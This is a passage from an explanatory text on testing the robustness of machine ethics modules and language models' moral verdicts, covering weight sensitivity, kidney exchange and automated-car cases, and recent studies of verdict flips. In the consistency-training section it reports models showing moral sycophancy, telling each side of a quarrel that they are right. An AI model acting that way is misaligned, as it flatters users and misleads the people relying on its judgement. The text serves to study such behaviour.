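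Calling a verdict "robust" is therefore informative only if the tester states the range of weights and gives a reason for it. A change of 10% is popular because it is convenient. A better reason for a range would be that it matched the spread of answers when the designers asked twenty geriatric nurses to set the weights. If everyone involved agreed only on the order of the three considerations, that would justify the fourth row. The last row is harder to justify, because it includes views that hardly anyone holds, such as giving a patient's autonomy no weight.

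How the weights are spread within the range also matters. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, studied a model by Kim and colleagues that infers people's moral weights from their choices. The model assumes that individuals' weights follow a narrow bell curve around a group average. Sivill refitted it to the choices of people who had driven a simulated car towards unavoidable collisions in virtual reality. When she let the weights spread more widely, the model was significantly better at predicting choices it had not been fitted to. If care workers are like those drivers, a tester who samples only weights near the average will leave out people with unusual priorities.

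### Which weight matters most?

Sampling gives the share of weights for which A wins, but it doesn't give the contribution of each weight to the variation. Variance-based analysis does. Tarantola and Saltelli (2011), in *Sensitivity Analysis should go Global*, recommend the version that the mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed. Let Y be the output of interest, such as A's lead. The first-order index of weight i is:

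S_i = Var(E[Y | w_i]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the numerator, the tester fixes the weight w_i at some value, averages Y over all the values the other weights could take, and repeats this for many values of w_i. The variance of those averages measures how much Y changes with w_i alone. Dividing it by the total variance of Y gives the share of that variance due to w_i alone.

If the three weights vary independently by up to 10% either way, with no rescaling, the weight on benefit accounts for 58% of the variance in A's lead, the weight on autonomy for 41% and the weight on harm avoidance for less than 1%. Such shares always add up to 100% when the inputs are independent and their effects simply add. If the designers wanted to pay for a survey to settle one of the weights, they should choose the weight on benefit.

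Tarantola and Saltelli give their formula for independent inputs, and weights that must add up to 1 are not independent. If benefit has a weight of 0.9, the other two share the remaining 0.1. Averaging over the other weights therefore does not isolate the effect of benefit, because they are small whenever benefit is large. Applying the formula to uniform draws from the whole triangle gives 0.57 for benefit, 0.89 for autonomy and 0.04 for harm avoidance, which adds up to 150% of the variance. The total exceeds 100% because the indices count the same change twice, once as a rise in benefit and once as the fall in autonomy that comes with it.

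A companion measure, the total-order index, fails even more completely. It is meant to capture a weight's whole contribution, including its interactions, by measuring how much variance remains once all the other weights are known. But any two of the three weights determine the third, so no variance remains and the total-order index of every weight is zero.

There are at least three ways around this:

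- **Vary the raw ratings.** Let people rate the importance of each consideration separately, say from 0 to 10, and treat these ratings as the inputs. They can vary independently, and the module rescales them afterwards. The indices then describe the ratings instead of the final weights.
- **Share out the overlap.** Shapley effects, which statisticians borrowed from game theory, imagine learning the weights one after another. Each weight gets credit for the variance that learning it removes, averaged over every possible order. In the triangle this gives autonomy 53%, benefit 37% and harm avoidance 10%, and these do add up to 100%.
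- **Plot the verdict.** With three weights, the tester can colour the triangle by the winning option and see where the boundary runs.

Which weight matters most also depends on the range tested. Benefit mattered most when the weights varied by 10%, but autonomy matters most over the whole triangle. The narrower test varied benefit more because 10% of its weight of 0.5 is a wider band than 10% of 0.3.

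It also depends on how the tester defines Y. A weight can account for most of the variance in the lead without ever changing the verdict, if the lead is large enough. A tester who cares only about verdicts can set Y to 1 when A wins and 0 when B wins.

### Adding or multiplying

All these methods vary the weights but keep the formula fixed. In *Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Triantaphyllou, Shu and colleagues (1998) show that the formula can matter just as much. They take three options with scores on four criteria and add up the weighted scores. The totals are 21.5, 22.0 and 20.0, so the second option wins. They then use a weighted product, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With the same scores and weights, the first option wins.

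Multiplying penalises an option more than adding does when it scores very badly on one consideration, because a score near zero makes the whole product small. A designer might want this if some harms should never be outweighed. For the care robot, A still scores higher under the weighted product, 0.50 to 0.46. But the break-even weight on benefit rises from 0.43 to 0.46, so the verdict no longer passes the 10% test, as it did under addition.

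### A kidney exchange where only the order mattered

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Software searches the pool for sets of swaps, and often more than one set would help the largest possible number of patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public opinion to break these ties.

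The researchers first asked 100 people which patient characteristics ought to count, and kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. Each had two possible values. The patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people, recruited online, chose who should receive a single kidney in each of the 28 pairs.

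Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the choices into weights. The model gives each profile a score p, and the predicted probability that a person chooses profile i over profile j is p_i / (p_i + p_j). The top profile has a score of 1 and the next has 0.236, so the predicted probability that a person chooses the top profile over the next is 1/1.236, or 81%.

The matching software first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney, ignoring their profiles. Then it picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help that many people. The weights therefore cannot reduce the number of transplants in that day's matching. Freedman and colleagues imposed this limit because they had not asked anybody whether, for example, two patients of one kind should outrank three of another.

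They tested the software on a simulated exchange with new pairs arriving daily, running it 20 times over five simulated years. About 62% of pairs found a match whether or not the software used the weights. Every profile did about equally well without the weights, but with them, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the effect was on pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough opportunities to match that ties hardly mattered.

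Then came the weight test. Freedman and colleagues doubted that the gaps between the scores meant much. The fact that people nearly always favour the top profile doesn't make saving that patient four times as important as saving the next. So they kept the order of the profiles and replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones that were almost equal:

| Patient | Fitted score | Evenly spaced score |
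|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1 | 1 |
| 30, rarely drinks, had cancer | 0.236 | 0.999 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 | 0.998 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 | 0.997 |
| 30, drinks heavily, had cancer | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| 70, rarely drinks, had cancer | 0.024 | 0.995 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 | 0.994 |
| 70, drinks heavily, had cancer | 0.003 | 0.993 |

This change is far bigger than 10% or 15%, and it made very little difference to who was matched. Other sets of weights that kept the same order gave similar results.

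This is because the software settles the simplest tie, between one patient and another, by choosing the patient with the higher score, whether the gap is 0.764 or 0.001. The size of the gap matters only in more complicated ties. Suppose the software must choose either one patient from the top row of the table and one from the bottom, or two from the second row. The first pair wins with the fitted scores, 1.003 to 0.472, but the second wins with the evenly spaced scores, 1.998 to 1.993. Such ties either were rare in the simulated pool or largely cancelled each other out.

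The finding would not carry over to an exchange that traded off the number of transplants against the patients' weights. Under the fitted scores, one patient from the top row outweighs two from the second, whereas under the evenly spaced scores two patients always outweigh one, so the exact weights would determine how many people received a kidney.

The test also did not vary the order of the rows, which turned out to be the one thing that mattered. Some of the majorities behind that order are modest. The fitted scores imply that about 70% of choices favour the second row over the third. A group more forgiving of heavy drinking might well reverse those two rows, and the software would then reverse its decisions in every simple tie between them. Freedman and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange should involve doctors, patients and other stakeholders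 in setting the weights.

In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) objects that software with fixed weights always favours the top profile, although some participants did not. She fitted a distribution of weights to the same survey and had the software draw a new set from it whenever a pair joined the pool. The software still matched about 62% of patients, but the gap between favoured and unfavoured profiles narrowed.

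Freedman measured success by where each recipient's profile ranked, from 1 to 8, in the preferences drawn for that donation. The median was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with fixed weights and 4.06 with no weights. The comparison favours her method because the software chose matches using the same drawn preferences that supplied the ranks. It still shows that testers can treat the spread of plausible weights as part of the design, not only as a source of error.

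### An automated car behind a cyclist

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, found much greater sensitivity to the weights in a traffic problem. An automated car is stuck behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit. There is no oncoming traffic, but solid lines forbid overtaking. The car has four possible trajectories. It can stay behind the cyclist, or cross the line to pass with a small, medium or large gap.

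The module scores each trajectory from three people's points of view. A policymaker wants the car to obey the rules of the road, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. Each person's score runs from 0 to 1, is averaged over the whole manoeuvre, and has a weight. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

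Suryana and colleagues then varied the weights and coloured a triangle by the winning trajectory, as in the third remedy above. Putting more weight on the cyclist made the trajectory with the large gap win, and putting more on the policymaker kept the car behind the bicycle. They report that minor shifts in the weights can change the choice abruptly. Testing only equal weights, as the evaluation of another ethical driving planner did, would not have shown this.

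Their formula also multiplies each trajectory's weighted total by a balance factor, which makes the plot harder to read. The factor is 1 when the three people have equal weight, shrinks as the weights become less equal, and reaches 0 if anyone has no weight. It is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so at any given weights it multiplies all four totals by the same number and can't change which trajectory wins.

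Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want strict compliance with the law may sometimes have to adjust the balance factor as well as the weights. Adjusting it would not help them choose a different trajectory. The factor affects the ranking only when it is zero, because every trajectory then scores zero and they all tie. This is why the plot shows no clear preference along the edges of the triangle, where one person has no weight, even though the weighted totals there may well differ.

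The balance factor does matter when the module compares a score with a fixed number. In the simulation, the car starts searching for alternatives when its score falls below 0.7. If the driver has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the formula gives a balance factor of about 0.40. Even a trajectory that completely satisfied all three people would then score about 0.40, so a car that used this score as its trigger would always be searching for alternatives.

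The scoring rules should be tested separately. The policymaker's score falls gradually as the car moves into the wrong lane and is still about 0.82 at a distance of one metre. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might treat crossing the line as all or nothing. If any crossing scored 0, the three overtaking trajectories would appeal much less to the policymaker, and the boundaries in the triangle would shift even if the weights stayed the same.

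### When is a flip a fault?

The kidney software ignored enormous changes in its weights and the car responded to small ones, but that doesn't make the first module better than the second. Whether a flip is a fault depends on the case. The earlier variations on the care robot's case show this well:

| Case | Margin and verdict at the designers' weights | Share of all possible weights for which A wins |
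|---|---|---|
| The patient refuses her medicine | 0.06 for A | 49% |
| She refuses, but she is confused | 0.18 for A | 72% |
| She refuses a vitamin tablet | 0.24 for B | 6% |

Cutting the weight on benefit by 15% flips the first verdict and leaves the other two unchanged, so the flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes, is one in three. The module is working correctly, because the first case is close. A nurse who cares a little more about autonomy than her colleague does could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion, and a module that represents both nurses' weights ought to give a different verdict for each. The same holds if the weights stand for someone's credences in rival moral theories.

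The flip becomes a fault if the module does not report it. Suppose the designers admit that any weight on benefit between 0.4 and 0.6 would be reasonable. The verdict then depends on a choice they cannot justify, and a robot that only announces "notify the doctor" conveys more certainty than its designers have. It could instead report that the case is close and ask a nurse. This matters most when the options have nearly equal scores but very different effects. Two trajectories may differ by a hundredth of a point in the car's calculation even though one of them takes the car within arm's length of the cyclist.

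A flip is also a fault when no reasonable person would change their mind. If a small change in the weights made the robot call the doctor about a vitamin tablet, the tester should suspect a wrong score or a missing consideration. Adjusting the weights until the flip disappears would be the wrong repair, though designers under pressure to pass a robustness test may be tempted to do it, even in close cases. Raising the weight on benefit to 0.7 would quadruple the care robot's margin and let the module pass at 15%, but it would also make the robot more likely to override patients, and nobody would have given a moral reason for that.

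Some modules are stable because the weights don't affect the verdict. In the smart home that would not evacuate, a tester could have raised the value of people's safety from 10 to 10,000 without changing the verdict, because the rule against using a bad thing as a means applied however much good would result.

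## Does the verdict change only when the moral facts change?

A tester who varies the weights assumes the scores are correct. But a person or a program had to estimate those scores, including the 0.80 that notifying the doctor gets for benefit to the patient. If an error lowers that score to 0.68, option A's total falls from 0.58 to 0.52 and the two options tie, although nothing about the patient or her medicine has changed.

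### How wrong can a score be?

The error that produces a tie is the margin divided by the weight. For A's benefit score that is 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12. The same division gives a break-even value for each of the six scores:

| Score | Designers' value | Value at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| A on benefit | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| B on benefit | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| A on autonomy | 0.2 | 0 |
| B on autonomy | 0.9 | none (it would have to be 1.1) |
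| A on harm avoidance | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B on harm avoidance | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Small errors in the scores can add up, as changes in the weights do. If every score may be off by up to 0.05, the worst combination lowers all of A's scores and raises all of B's. Because the weights add up to 1, this cuts A's lead by 0.10. To guarantee that errors don't change the verdict, each score must be accurate to within 0.03, which is half the margin. Errors rarely all fall in the worst direction. If they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, B comes out ahead about 8% of the time.

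Errors that affect both options equally do not change the verdict. If the robot overestimates the benefit of A and of B by 0.1, both totals rise by 0.05 and the difference between them stays the same.

Large errors usually start before the scoring. If the robot misreads a label and mistakes a vitamin tablet for heart medicine, the benefit score for calling the doctor rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the verdict changes from B to A. To find this fault, a tester has to change what the robot sees or reads, because making small changes to the scores won't reveal it.

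### Edits that should matter and edits that should not

A language model has no scores to adjust, so the tester can only edit the description of the case. The tester writes two versions, runs both, and compares the verdicts. As before, replacing the patient's medicine with a vitamin tablet should change the verdict, but changing her surname should not.

The tester needs the flip rate for both irrelevant and relevant edits, and hopes it will be low for the first and high for the second. A module that always calls the doctor has a flip rate of 0% for both kinds of edit, and one that decides by coin toss has a rate of 50% for both.

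Language models generate text partly at random, so their verdicts can change when the same case is run again. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. If a model's verdict is "notify the doctor" in nine runs out of ten, two runs on the same text will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If 18% of verdicts also change when the tester edits the surname, the surname has probably made no difference.

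The tester should compare one run on the original cases with one run on the edited versions, then compare two runs on the originals, using the same cases both times. The effect of the edit is the share of verdicts that change in the first comparison minus the share that change in the second. This difference needs a margin of error. If 75 verdicts out of 1,000 change after the edit and 60 change on a rerun, the difference is 1.5 percentage points, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 2 points.

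### Everyday conflicts, retold

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran paired tests on 2,939 posts from *Am I the Asshole?*, the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts from January to March 2025 to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. For each post, a model had to say whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information.

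Another language model then rewrote every post in 11 ways:

- Three surface edits removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail, or added an irrelevant one such as the weather.
- Two changes of point of view retold the story either in the first person without the forum's slang, or in the third person about "the main person".
- Six persuasive edits added a cue such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

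Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict, although one reviewer noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Four models, all since superseded, produced 129,156 judgements of the rewritten posts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the model's most common verdict over three runs of the original post.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive edits | Noise floor |
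|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits have little effect on the verdicts, because the flip rate of 7.5% lies within the 4–13% of posts on which the models' verdicts varied between runs of the unedited text. This comparison is too generous to the models, because three runs have more chances to differ than one. The noise floor in the table is the share of posts on which three runs of the original were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a single run that departs from the majority. If a model gives one of two verdicts 90% of the time, three runs will differ in 27% of cases, but a fresh run on the same text will depart from the majority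 in only 12%.

If there were only two possible verdicts, noise alone would produce a flip rate between one third and two thirds of this floor. That is roughly 1–3% for GPT-4.1, well below its flip rate of 7.3%, and roughly 4–9% for DeepSeek V3, which could account for all of its 8.2%. These figures are approximate because the models in the study chose among five verdicts. But GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exceed even the published floor, so surface edits probably do change some verdicts, though not many.

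Across all the edits, 58% of the flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, with a flip rate of 8.9%. Verdicts that blamed no one flipped much more often, although the paper gives their flip rate as 54.0% in one place and 30.2% in another.

A model's verdict on a post was also more likely to flip if its answers already varied between repeated runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this variation as entropy, which is zero when every answer is the same and rises as the answers spread out. The strength of the link is unclear, because the abstract gives correlations between entropy and flips of 0.37 to 0.71 across the four models, but the results section gives 0.23 to 0.49. The lower figures are safer to quote, because for these entropy was calculated from 14 runs and flips were counted against a separate run, so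 a single odd answer could not inflate both. A correlation of 0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in flip rates between posts, and 0.49 for about 24%. A tester who edited only the posts with unstable answers would therefore miss many others whose verdicts would flip.

The persuasive edits are harder to interpret. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is new evidence about the narrator, so a judge might reasonably respond to it. Surprisingly, protesting one's innocence raised the overall share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one case, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, given that caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Perhaps the models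 treat a lack of self-doubt as a moral fact about the narrator, as some people would.

### Does it matter who tells the story?

A verdict can reasonably flip when the point of view changes, because the evidence changes even though the events and the moral facts stay the same. The judge has only an account of the events, and how far to trust it depends on who gives it. "I only raised my voice a little" comes from an interested party, so a sensible judge has less reason to believe it than a neutral narrator's statement that the main person raised their voice a little.

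If distrust of interested narrators explained the flips, the models should have blamed narrators less when a neutral voice told the story. But about 60% of the flips that changed whether the narrator was to blame went towards blame, counting the first-person and third-person rewrites together, so this explanation seems poor.

The first-person rewrites kept the same narrator, yet 21.3% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 27.3% for the third-person rewrites. Most of the instability therefore has a cause other than the change of narrator. One possible cause is that the rewrites use the question "Am I at fault?" instead of "Am I the asshole?" The answers can differ, since someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault without being an asshole. Another possible cause is that the models received evaluation instructions tailored to each format.

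Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change things that matter morally, such as how prominent someone's intentions are. A cleaner test would change the narrator but keep the question, instructions and possible answers fixed. Until someone runs that test, the 24.3% is best read as the combined effect of several changes.

### The same case under different instructions

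Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts fixed and changed only the instructions. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative reversed that order, and another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate text where developers tell a model how to behave. On unedited posts, each of these changes flipped nearly 23% of the verdicts. In a larger sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the structured prompts agreed with one another 67.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55.

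Consistency on repeated prompts doesn't guarantee stability under other changes. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when it saw the same prompt again, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message.

A fourth prompt gave the models only the post and did not ask for a verdict. They mostly replied with sympathy and practical advice, and another language model had to infer each verdict from the reply. Of these inferred verdicts, 55% flipped, and the share against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. However, the inferring model matched two human raters only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. It agreed with them much better on whether the reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is better supported than the 55% flip rate.

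Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the choice of prompt flips more verdicts than anything else they tried. Their sample exaggerates the difference because it contained an unusually large share of posts whose verdicts flip easily. It had equal numbers of posts from each of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full collection blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable.

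Four models that reasoned at length before answering still flipped 19.4% of verdicts on the 1,200 posts. Their verdicts agreed across prompts only 37.9% of the time when their reasoning showed them rechecking a conclusion under every prompt, against 76.2% when they never rechecked. This is probably because harder cases prompt more rechecking. A flip rate applies to one particular prompt, so the care robot's tester should use the prompt the robot will have in the patient's home.

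### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, looked for verdicts that flipped because of grammar alone. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether to steal to pay for medical care. Each dilemma came with a proposed decision in one of four phrasings, and the model had to agree or disagree. To compare the phrasings, they converted each answer into a judgement about the act. Agreeing that someone should steal counts as endorsing theft, and so does disagreeing that they should not steal.

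They ran every phrasing 30 times and subtracted the lowest rate of endorsement from the highest. This index is 0 if the model endorses every phrasing equally often and 1 if it always endorses one phrasing and never endorses another. It averaged 0.52 overall, 0.36 for commercial models from both the United States and China, and 0.81 for small open-source models from the United States. The small model OLMo 3 7B scored 1.00, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00.

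The scores for the small open-source models look alarming. When the proposal was that someone should not do the act, they endorsed the act 80% of the time. Elkins and Chun suspect that these models respond to words such as "rob the store" and overlook the "not". But turning the endorsements back into the original answers suggests a duller explanation:

| Proposal | Answers counted as endorsing the act | Answers that were "disagree" |
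|---|---|---|
| They should do it | 29% | 71% |
| They should not do it | 80% | 80% |
| Pursue the goal even if it takes the act | 46% | 54% |
| Do not pursue the goal if it takes the act | 97% | 97% |

The small models disagreed with most of what they read, however it was phrased. A model that answered "disagree" to everything would count as endorsing the act 0% of the time under the first phrasing and 100% under the second, which gives an index of 1.00. That would be a serious defect, but the model would not actually be endorsing robbery.

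The scoring can also penalise a coherent view. Suppose a nurse thinks that the care robot may either call the doctor or accept the refusal. She therefore disagrees both that it should call the doctor and that it should not, and her index is also 1.00. The scoring works only if every act is either required or forbidden, but Elkins and Chun chose their dilemmas to be ambiguous. Adding "either is acceptable" as a third answer would fix this.

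The index can be above zero even for a model that ignores the phrasing. If such a model were evenly split on a dilemma, its four rates would differ by chance, and with 30 runs each, the highest would exceed the lowest by about 0.19 on average. Elkins and Chun call a model robust on a dilemma if it scores below 0.2, so this model would often fail to count as robust. But noise cannot explain an average of 0.52, and the effect persisted when they turned the randomness off.

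### Do models shift when people do?

Stability under irrelevant edits is only half of what a tester wants. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used edits that psychologists have found to change people's judgements. In one of their scenarios, a criminal gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. There are three variations:

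- One spells out the consequences, by adding that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- One adds emotion, by describing the hostages' screams on a recording.
- One adds a relationship, by making the hostages your family.

Sauter and Schirmer wrote such variations for 302 dilemmas and gave them to 22 models. They ran each version 60 times, changing the form of the question and the order of the options so that neither could distort the average. Nearly all the models broke the moral rule more often in the variations than in the original dilemmas, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large for models that had rarely broken rules in the originals as for the others.

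The survey of 132 people covered 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of each dilemma. People also moved towards breaking the rule, by 12.2 points when the victim was made a relative or friend, 10.5 when emotional detail was added and 8.3 when the consequences were made explicit. The models, by contrast, responded most to consequences and least to relationships on average.

Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same dilemmas as people did. GPT-4o Mini matched people's overall leaning on 65% of the original dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model, matched it on only 35%, but its shifts followed people's more closely for consequences (correlation 0.52, against 0.40 for GPT-4o Mini) and for emotion (0.61 against 0.50).

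These correlations are uncertain. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 is hard to distinguish from chance. The human shifts are noisy too. If the participants were spread evenly, about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma, and the typical sampling error in the difference between two groups of that size is around 12 points, as large as the average shift. The study supports the claim that people and models both respond to context, but it gives much weaker evidence about which models respond as people do.

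The study also lacks a control. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant edits, so we don't know how much the models' verdicts would have changed if the added clause had been about the weather. Spelling out the consequences adds that the gang might commit further crimes, which seems a good reason to reconsider, but mentioning the screams adds little that a reader could not have guessed.

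Even if a model matched people perfectly, that would not settle whether the verdict ought to change. A utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally would say it makes no difference whose family the gang has taken, and would consider the largest shift in people's verdicts a mistake. Others think we owe more to our relatives, and would fault a model that did not shift. Sauter and Schirmer showed in one small model that developers can raise or lower this sensitivity by adjusting the model's internal activity, though doing so lowered its scores on general tests by one to three points. The level of sensitivity is therefore a design choice, and designers need a moral reason for the level they choose.

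### Do the verdicts form a ranking?

A paired test compares two verdicts on versions of one case. A tester can also check whether verdicts on different cases fit together. Suppose a module judges that deceiving the patient is worse than overriding her, that overriding her is worse than telling her family about her illness, and that telling her family is worse than deceiving her. Each judgement may sound reasonable, but no ranking from worst to least bad can fit all three. They violate transitivity, the requirement that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. A language model can fail this test, but a weighted sum with fixed scores can't, because it ranks options by their numerical totals.

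*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast. The test used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs against seven moral principles: authority, fairness, liberty, loyalty, sanctity, care for people's feelings, and care for their physical well-being. One described a boy setting traps to kill stray cats, and another an American ambassador joking in Britain about how stupid Americans are.

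Seven wrongs make 21 pairs, and for each pair the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which was worse. The researchers used six groups of wrongs, from more to less severe, and presented every pair in both orders. With five models, this gives 5 × 6 × 2 = 60 sets of choices. They read the model's probability for each answer directly instead of sampling replies, so random variation between runs could not affect the results. They then checked each set against three standards:

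| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits the more probable answer in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking fits, and every answer that follows it has a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings produces all the probabilities | 13 |

The mixture allows for a model that draws on several moral outlooks, as a panel of people would, but it still rules out some patterns of judgment. If a model always judges x worse than y and y worse than z, then every ranking in the mixture ranks x as worse than z, so the model must always judge x worse than z. A model that did so only half the time would meet the first standard but fail this one.

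The models met the first standard far more often than chance would predict, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of choice among seven wrongs are transitive. GPT-5.2 met that standard in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight successes at the 90% level.

The effect of presentation order is more worrying. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. This measure is strict, since it counts even a swap between two neighbours in the ranking, but some changes were much larger. In one group, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in one order and the second least bad in the other.

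The order of the options could also produce a ranking when the model has no moral preference. If every pair presents its two wrongs in the order of one fixed list, a model that always chooses the first option produces a transitive ranking, and swapping the options in each pair reverses it. A tester who used only one order would give this model a perfect score for transitivity.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 sets, as many evaluations do. Four of the five models now had a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as people tend to rank them. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. Averaging can also make consistent judgments look inconsistent. Suppose a model's probabilities of judging x worse than y, y worse than z, and x worse than z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in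 another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45 form a cycle.

Averaging over both orders cancels a model's habit of favouring whichever option comes first, while keeping any real preference. But a user gets one answer to one prompt, so the averaged ranking doesn't describe the deployed system unless that system also averages. The ranking may also reflect the severity of the examples rather than the principles. In every group, human raters had judged the physical harms, such as dead cats, more severe than the acts of disloyalty, such as an ambassador's tactlessness.

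The study switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, so it can't show whether deliberation would help. Testing for transitivity can reveal verdicts that don't fit any ranking of wrongs, but it can't show whether a ranking is right, since a model that consistently ranked the ambassador's joke as worse than torture would pass.

### Training a model to be consistent

A consistency test is attractive as a training target because it needs no reference standard. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma 4 4B, a small language model from Google, to argue well about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgements.

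They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to confirm that in each one the character could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical perspectives, including Kantianism and utilitarianism. For each prompt it wrote eight arguments, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. They then trained the model by rewarding the arguments that won.

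The model's behaviour on other tests changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that flip when the options change places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Moral sycophancy | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct morals chosen for fables | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Moral sycophancy means siding with whoever is telling the story. The test presents a conflict from both sides, and the model fails if it tells each person that they are right. The care robot would fail by telling the patient that she was right to refuse her medicine and then telling her daughter that she was right to insist on it. Accepting the user's framing means answering a question without challenging its assumptions, such as advising the daughter how to hide the tablets when she should not be hiding them at all.

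The training more than halved the flips caused by reordering the options but barely changed the sycophancy. Sycophancy is also an inconsistency, because when both parties narrate the same quarrel, the narrator can be wholly in the right and the other party in the wrong in at most one version. Since a model can become consistent under one edit and not another, there is good reason to name the edit when calling a module consistent.

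It probably flipped less because it had become more decisive. The share of its replies that gave only indirect advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. If reordering the options lowers the probability of a verdict by 0.10, a model at 0.55 drops to 0.45 and flips, while a model at 0.80 drops to 0.70 and doesn't. Pushing every probability towards 0 or 1 therefore removes flips whether or not the verdicts are right, just as raising the care robot's weight on benefit would.

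The gain also did not extend to arguments written by people. When the trained model compared these, its preference changed with their order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The evidence that the model's judgement became worse is weaker than the evidence that it failed to improve. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as well as moral judgement. The model itself scored how often it accepted the user's framing, though a larger model confirmed that the rate had risen. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested one small model and trained each version only once. Two variants of the training, one using invented rather than literary dilemmas, also reduced the flips without reducing sycophancy.

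They got most of the consistency without any training by putting four chosen examples of good answers in the original model's prompt. Only 2.1% of its verdicts then flipped with the order of the options, and its sycophancy fell to 26.8%. But the model also labeled 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts, more than five times as often as before.

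## Does a model of moral judgement predict people and cases it has not seen?

People who fit a model to human choices usually want it to predict what people would choose in new cases, as well as give consistent verdicts. Suppose the care robot's designers have recorded whether nurses would call the doctor in 500 cases where a patient refused medicine. A program that stored all 500 answers would reproduce them perfectly, but it could not predict the nurses' answer when a patient refused a medicine that wasn't in the record. The designers therefore have to test the model on answers they didn't use to fit it.

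### Cross-validation step by step

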